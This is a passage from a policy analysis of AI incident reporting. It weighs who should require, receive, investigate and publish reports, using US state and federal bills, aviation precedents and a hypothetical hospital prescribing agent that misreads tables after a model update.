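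Trade secrets are a stronger objection to exposure reports than to incident reports, because usage figures can show how fast a company's business is growing, which it may reasonably want to hide. The authority could receive exact figures and publish only totals, but if only two companies sell a certain kind of agent, each can subtract its own usage from the total to learn its rival's. Publishing broad bands would prevent this and still let outsiders estimate a rate to within a factor of two or so, which is much better than having no figure.

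Privacy is harder to protect. The conversations that matter most to investigators may concern suicide, illness or crime. Companies can leave them out of routine reports and send only counts and summaries. But somebody must still keep the originals, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people after a company has removed their names. They also acknowledge that collecting less personal data makes incidents harder to trace. A company could delete most logs after a short period and preserve the relevant ones as soon as it suspects an incident, but it would then lose evidence of harms that take longer to appear, however the reporting form is designed.

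The most serious objection is that a duty to report discourages companies from looking for incidents. Suppose two companies each have 100 reportable incidents a year. One monitors its systems well and finds 80, while the other finds ten. The careful company files eight times as many reports and attracts most of the bad publicity. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations this kind of reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend reducing the burden of filing and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. The Act's 72-hour deadline may make this worse. According to the signing memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company can delay the deadline by putting off that decision.

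A safe harbour helps only after a company has found an incident. A more direct approach is to require companies to check a random sample of their systems' activity and report the result even if they find nothing. If reviewers examined 10,000 conversations and found three harmful replies, the estimated rate would be 300 per million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 880. The sample provides both the number of incidents and the exposure (here, the number of conversations reviewed), and a company cannot lower its reported rate by monitoring less. The reviewers would have to apply a common standard, and an outsider would have to check some of their work.

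Random samples of conversations are of little use for studying rare harms. If one conversation in a million leads to a serious injury, a sample of 10,000 has about a 99% chance of containing none. Even a reviewer who read such a conversation might not learn that anyone had been hurt. Records of these harms will therefore still depend on people coming forward. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Requiring companies to run a complaints channel and report how many complaints they receive would therefore capture some incidents that their own monitoring had missed.

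## Who should require the reports, and who should receive them?

A company can sample its chatbot's conversations and count the complaints it receives, but the results stay inside the company unless someone has the authority to demand them. Someone also has to combine them with other companies' figures and publish the totals. Compulsory reporting involves four jobs: requiring reports, receiving them, investigating incidents and publishing data. One agency could do all four, or several could divide them.

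NHTSA does all four for self-driving cars. This arrangement is simple, but the data are then collected to suit one agency's purpose. NHTSA uses crash reports mainly to find defects, and it declined to collect the mileage that risk modellers want. In American aviation, three agencies divide the work. The FAA regulates airlines, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and NASA collects confidential reports and publishes them without names.

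At least nine kinds of body could do some of this work for AI.

| Body | Legal power | Technical skill | Coverage | Independence and trust | Freedom to release data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | Strong in its sector | Knows the sector better than AI | One sector | Companies fear penalties | Depends on sector law |
| Central AI authority | Strong, if a statute grants it | Can concentrate AI specialists | All sectors | Companies fear penalties | Depends on the statute |
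| US state | Strong, unless Congress overrides it | Hard to build in every state | Companies under its law | Companies fear penalties | Often limited to totals |
| Federal frontier AI regulator | Strong, if Congress acts | Can draw on federal AI staff | The largest developers | Open to political pressure | Depends on the statute |
| Non-regulatory hub | None of its own | Good, if at a technical agency | Whoever chooses to report | High | Good, once names are gone |
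| Investigation board | Needs a right to evidence | High in each case | A few serious incidents | High | Good for causes |
| Securities regulator | Strong over listed companies | Financial | Incidents that matter to investors | Companies fear lawsuits | Public from the start |
| Insurance supervisor | Strong over insurers | Claims and losses | Insured losses | AI companies not directly involved | Good for totals |
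| International body | None over companies | Can pool experts | Many countries | Depends on its members | Depends on its members |

The main argument for having different bodies require and receive the reports is that no single body combines legal power, wide coverage and the trust of the people who would report.

### Sector regulators or a central authority

One advantage of using sector regulators is that they already exist. A health regulator can demand a hospital's records and judge whether a dose was dangerous, which an AI specialist usually can't. But one general-purpose model can cause problems in several sectors at once, and no sector regulator is responsible for noticing the pattern across them.

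Shaffer Shane makes this case for Britain in *AI incident reporting*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation. Britain leaves much of its AI regulation to existing regulators. Shaffer Shane expects some of them to collect some incident reports, but thinks these will probably miss new kinds of harm from the most capable models. The paper therefore recommends a central function in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

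The department would first set up reporting of incidents in the government's own use of AI, such as a system wrongly stopping someone's benefits. It would then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and build the capacity to investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The database would cover the most urgent gap first and could eventually hold every British regulator's reports.

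Starting with the public sector is sensible, because ministers can, without a new law, order their own departments to report incidents. Governments can also require this of their suppliers. White House memoranda in 2024 required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies, according to Wei and Heim. But a ministry database would not by itself oblige other private companies to report.

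CSET proposes a federated system, in which a single national authority sets minimum requirements, and other agencies or private organisations adapt them and collect the reports. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have their own channel. CSET bases the proposal partly on American healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It warns that relying on state initiatives or sector guidelines would have a similar result for AI.

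Agencies that adapt the reporting requirements may count incidents differently. If a health regulator counts every patient affected and a financial regulator counts every fault, a single fault that affects 40 patients and 40 bank customers would be recorded as 40 incidents by the health regulator and one by the financial regulator. The national authority would have to set the unit of counting and let agencies vary only the details.

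China has moved towards a single recipient for incident reports. Convergence Analysis's *AI incident reporting* describes the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft measure to consolidate reporting duties scattered across several cybersecurity laws. A single recipient makes incidents easier to count, but companies have little reason to be candid with an authority that also polices what their models may output.

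### A hospital's AI agent under two designs

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in California uses an AI agent to prepare prescriptions for patients who are going home. A software company built the agent on another developer's frontier model. After that developer updates the model, the agent begins to misread tables and puts the wrong dose of a blood thinner in 40 patients' prescriptions. Pharmacists catch 36 of the errors, but four patients take the wrong dose and one dies. Because of the same update, a bank's agent also misreads tables and sends payments to the wrong accounts.

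If reporting depends on sector regulators, the hospital reports the death to the state health department. If the agent legally counts as a medical device, the hospital also reports it to the FDA and the software company, and the company sends the FDA its own report. One death then produces three official records in two agencies. If the agent doesn't count as a device, the FDA may not receive a report at all.

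The model's developer probably has no duty to report in either case, because a misread table is not one of SB 53's critical safety incidents. The developer knows about the update but may never learn of the death. The 36 errors that pharmacists caught may appear only in the hospital's files. The bank reports its losses to a financial regulator or to nobody. Neither the bank's regulator nor the hospital's has any reason to suspect the model.

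Under CSET's design, the hospital, the software company and the developer could all have a duty to report. A pharmacist could add a voluntary report and the dead patient's family could file a citizen report, so the same death might now have five or more records. But there would be fewer gaps. Dixon and Frase, who worked out what CSET's reports should contain, would make reporting near misses compulsory, so the 36 errors would have to be reported. If every form named the model and its version, an analyst could search for other incidents involving that version and find the one at the bank.

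The link could still fail. The hospital may not know which model its agent uses, and then only the software company's report would include it. If the financial regulator had made the model's name optional in its version of the form, the bank's report might not match any other.

### One channel or several

Duplicate reports inflate a count, but they can also show how many incidents everyone has missed. Say that hospitals report 60 incidents in a year, software companies report 50, and 30 of these are the same. Together they have reported 80 different incidents. The software companies reported half of the incidents that hospitals knew about. If they also reported half of all the others, then:

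estimated total = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

About 20 incidents would therefore be missing from both sets. The calculation assumes that a hospital's report doesn't make a software company's report more likely. In practice, both are more likely to report a death than a minor error, so the true total would probably be above 100. Such an estimate requires at least two reporting channels and someone to match the reports.

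Collecting reports through several channels also uncovers more incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified some too. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had problems with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A public authority that relied on users to contact it would miss most of the problems they know about. It would do better to require companies that serve the public to pass on the complaints they receive.

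The argument for a single channel is that it spares reporters from working out which regulator is responsible. Wei and Heim point to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center. Someone who sees a chemical spill or a railway accident contacts the centre, which forwards the report to the environmental or railway regulator. A hospital could report an incident to a similar centre for AI without first deciding whether its agent was a medical device.

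Such a centre would have to separate out the reports that could help attackers and restrict who sees them. An account of how an agent misread a table helps other hospitals avoid the same error, but an account of how an attacker took control of an agent could help others do the same.

It would also have to decide how much detail to ask for. Reviewers of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* said that a form detailed enough for every industry would overburden businesses that use AI agents. The suggested compromise is for an AI reporting system to record general types of agent failure and leave the rest to existing regulators. In the hospital example, the AI record would show that the agent misread a table after a model update, and the health record would list the drug, the dose and the injury. Both records would need the same incident number so that people could connect the cause to the harm.

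### A regulator or a neutral collector

The most detailed American proposal for a neutral collector is a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Message Incoming*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Robusto makes the same proposal in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Because the papers share an author, they are better counted as one proposal than as independent support.

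Congress would create the hub by statute, which would protect its funding and let it promise confidentiality. Companies, researchers, employees and the public could report both incidents and hazards, and could reveal their identities only to the hub's staff. Contributors might see the data earlier or in more detail than others, but would lose that access if they refused to share even a redacted version of their own reports. Better access would give companies a reason to take part, though they could still submit only their least embarrassing incidents.

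Croxton and colleagues estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. They mention that the American programme for compulsory cyber incident reports received $73.9 million in 2024, three to seven times as much.

Both papers propose NIST as the hub because it sets standards but doesn't punish companies. NIST already runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, and nearly 300 organisations had joined its AI safety consortium. Croxton and colleagues also considered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has more reporting systems but, they believe, no expertise in harms such as algorithmic discrimination or help with biological weapons. Trout and colleagues favour NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give the centre a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House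 Science*, 2026).

The case for having a neutral body collect reports rests mostly on aviation. Wei and Heim call NASA's confidential reporting system the gold standard and attribute part of its success to the fact that NASA does not regulate airlines. They also argue that a regulator may prefer not to receive many reports, because a long list of incidents could suggest that it has failed at its job, while a neutral collector has less reason to fear a high number.

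However, companies may not join even a neutral system. NASA also ran the confidential reporting system for American railways, and few railway companies joined. The proposed AI hub would be less neutral than NASA. Croxton and colleagues would let its staff share incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. They propose limiting retribution against companies that volunteer incidents, but don't specify how. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise against reporting on those terms. Even voluntary reporting has struggled in Congress, where two bills related to an incident database failed to become law in 2024.

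The evidence on the number of reports favours regulators. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who have a legal duty to report, supply 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. Reporting to an enforcement authority may also prevent harm. Aniket Kesari found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, possibly because companies became more careful. A neutral collector might get franker reports but lose this preventive effect.

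Lawmakers can make reporting compulsory and name a body without enforcement powers to receive the reports. European aviation comes close. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes an EU regulation that has both compulsory and voluntary reporting, protects staff who report honest mistakes, and requires authorities to remove identifying details. The paper suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. A regulator could keep the power to fine a company for failing to report, while a safe harbour protected the report's contents. This seems better than either a purely voluntary hub or a regulator that uses every report as evidence.

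The case for an independent body is stronger for investigating incidents than for collecting reports. CSET wants a new agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend changes, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no power to regulate. Wei and Heim report that the board lets outside experts and the companies involved take part in its investigations, and that companies cooperate partly to learn what it finds. In the hospital case, an investigator needs the history of the update from the developer, the agent's logs from the software company, and the patients' records from the hospital.

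A board would need a legal right to that evidence. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach needed OpenAI's permission, and a company with more to hide could have refused. The board would also have to publish technical findings that might displease companies where its AI specialists used to work or might work next. Its independence would therefore depend on its hiring rules as well as its place in government.

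### Securities regulators and insurance supervisors

Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require disclosure of severe AI incidents, on the model of US securities rules for cyberattacks. Those rules give a listed company four business days to disclose an attack after deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Disclosures under such rules are public, so modellers would not need permission to use them.

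The materiality test suits investors better than modellers. A $20 million loss is 20% of annual revenue for a software company that takes in $100 million, but 0.04% for a developer that takes in $50 billion, so probably only the software company would have to disclose it. A modeller who used these disclosures to estimate the size of AI losses would therefore miss many large losses at the largest companies. The disclosures might also leave out an incident that killed a patient at one hospital, because it might not be material to either company.

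Rules for listed companies also don't cover private ones. Anthropic filed for a planned stock-market listing only in October 2026, according to Hoefer, after most of the incidents it disclosed that year had happened. Lawmakers could copy the speed and openness of the securities rules but set the threshold by harm, such as any death or any loss above $1 million, and include private companies too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes rules similar to the securities regulator's but does not require the same regulator to enforce them, so its proposal is compatible with this approach.

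Insurance supervisors would receive different information. Trout and colleagues want insurers to report their totals for AI cover to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates American state supervisors, and the Council of Lloyd's, which oversees the London insurance market. They also want the Council of Lloyd's and Britain's insurance regulator to press insurers to end "silent" cover by a fixed date. That would help modellers as well as insurers, because a claims handler has little reason to record that an AI agent caused a loss if the policy doesn't mention AI. Once policies deal with AI explicitly, claims can be labelled and counted.

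New York may be able to compare reported incidents with insurance claims, because its new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The law would have to allow the comparison, and few ordinary claims would match a reported incident because the RAISE Act's threshold for reporting is so high.

### State law or federal law

Congress can pre-empt state laws, replacing them with a federal law on the same subject. Supporters of a federal duty argue that one definition and one recipient would prevent duplicate reports. CSET's warning about inconsistent state data also supports this argument. California, New York and Illinois have reduced the inconsistency by using similar definitions, but a developer could still have to report the same incident to all three.

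Defenders of state law reply that the states have acted and Congress has not. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complains that a federal draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Under a floor, a state could add near misses or usage figures to its own reports, but a ceiling would prevent this even if the federal form proved inadequate.

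CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats state laws as experiments that could become a model for federal law. It finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. A federal law based on the ones that passed would be uniform, but would probably keep their high thresholds.

The draft Haworth criticised was the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the proposed override of state laws and a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it in that form.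 It asked for narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of part of the draft. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and undergo independent audits. The reports would therefore go to a federal official with regulatory duties, in the same department as NIST.

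*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says it would pre-empt state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate deployers, protect minors and set conditions for the AI they buy. California could therefore still require the hospital in the earlier example to report, but could not require the model's developer to file a matching report with the state. Unless the state and federal governments agreed to share records, each would have only one of the two reports on the incident.

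The commentary also finds that the bill has no severability clause tying the pre-emption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state rules could remain in force without them. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, collects praise for the bill. In it, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute calls the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready.

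Both problems could leave a gap in the incident record. If pre-emption began at once but the Commerce Department took 18 months to set up its system, developers would have no duty to report in the meantime, and a modeller could mistake the lack of reports for a lack of incidents. Congress could avoid this by adding a sentence that keeps each state's reporting duty in force until the federal one takes effect.

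It is uncertain whether any of this will happen. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Three days later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

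Opponents also dispute attempts to override state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that EPIC, a privacy group, had contested every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025. At the start of December 2026, the state laws still stood, and the federal government relied on voluntary channels, including one that the White House task force was designing.

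For risk modelling, a federal duty would be better than three state duties if it covered at least as many incidents and required the authority to publish data. A federal duty with the same narrow definition of an incident would mostly save developers paperwork. Modellers would gain more from a broad duty in one large state than from a narrow duty nationwide, if that state published its data.

### Reports that cross borders

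A faulty model update can reach hospitals in ten countries on the same day. If each country's authority sees two similar errors, they may all dismiss the errors as isolated, but someone who saw all 20 would suspect the model.

According to Wei and Heim, a United Nations advisory group has called for a global reporting system. Nuclear power offers a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, research reactors and facilities that handle nuclear fuel. But an international body for AI would depend on governments to make companies report, and few governments do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions, two of them from the EU, that set both a deadline for reporting serious incidents and a penalty for missing it.

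Australia may also require reports. In September 2026 its government consulted on national standards for AI companies and data centres. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026), from a journalist's newsletter, says that the proposals could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents and could include safety arrangements for frontier models. The reports' usefulness to a modeller would depend on how the final law defines "rogue", since a prescription error probably wouldn't qualify.

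National security may limit what governments share. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legally required national system aimed at security threats from AI systems already in use. It classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research. A security agency would be well placed to receive reports about a stolen model or a planned biological attack, but it would keep much of the record secret, so it would be a poor choice as the only recipient of reports about prescriptions and refunds.

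An international body could start with less ambitious work, such as a common reporting form, a shared way to identify models and a yearly exchange of incident totals. The OECD already has a common form. National authorities would keep the power to investigate and punish, and could withhold the few reports that would endanger security if shared.

### Who should publish the data

Publication gets the least attention of the four jobs, though outside modellers depend on it most. European authorities may receive detailed reports that nobody else sees, and California will release only a yearly summary. An agency busy with enforcement has little reason to publish more, because each release takes work and may provoke complaints from the companies involved.

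*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different versions of a report for different readers, with the fullest going only to courts and to researchers who need to reproduce an incident. Public reports would avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of cases. Broader categories give less detail but make companies and customers harder to identify. If a hypothetical authority sorted 500 reports by three developers, ten sectors, twelve months and six types of harm, it would have 2,160 possible combinations, most of them empty. Where a combination contained only one report, a reader could often work out which company and customer it described. If the authority used only the three developers, four groups of sectors and four quarters of the year, it would have 48 combinations with an average of about ten reports in each.

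Those 48 figures would protect companies better, but a modeller could not use them to find out which safeguard failed. The authority could let approved researchers and insurers examine the detailed records under a duty of confidentiality, and could check their results before release. Croxton and colleagues would reserve the best access for contributors, which rewards reporting but could shut out academics who have no incidents to contribute. A statute could guarantee access to both groups.

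The publisher also needs exposure figures, which a different agency from the one receiving the incident reports may hold. It would have to obtain both and match them by system, version and period. A statistical office or a non-regulatory body such as NIST could do this without using the figures to punish anyone. It would need a legal right to the data and a fixed publication date, so that a government embarrassed by the results could not quietly delay them.
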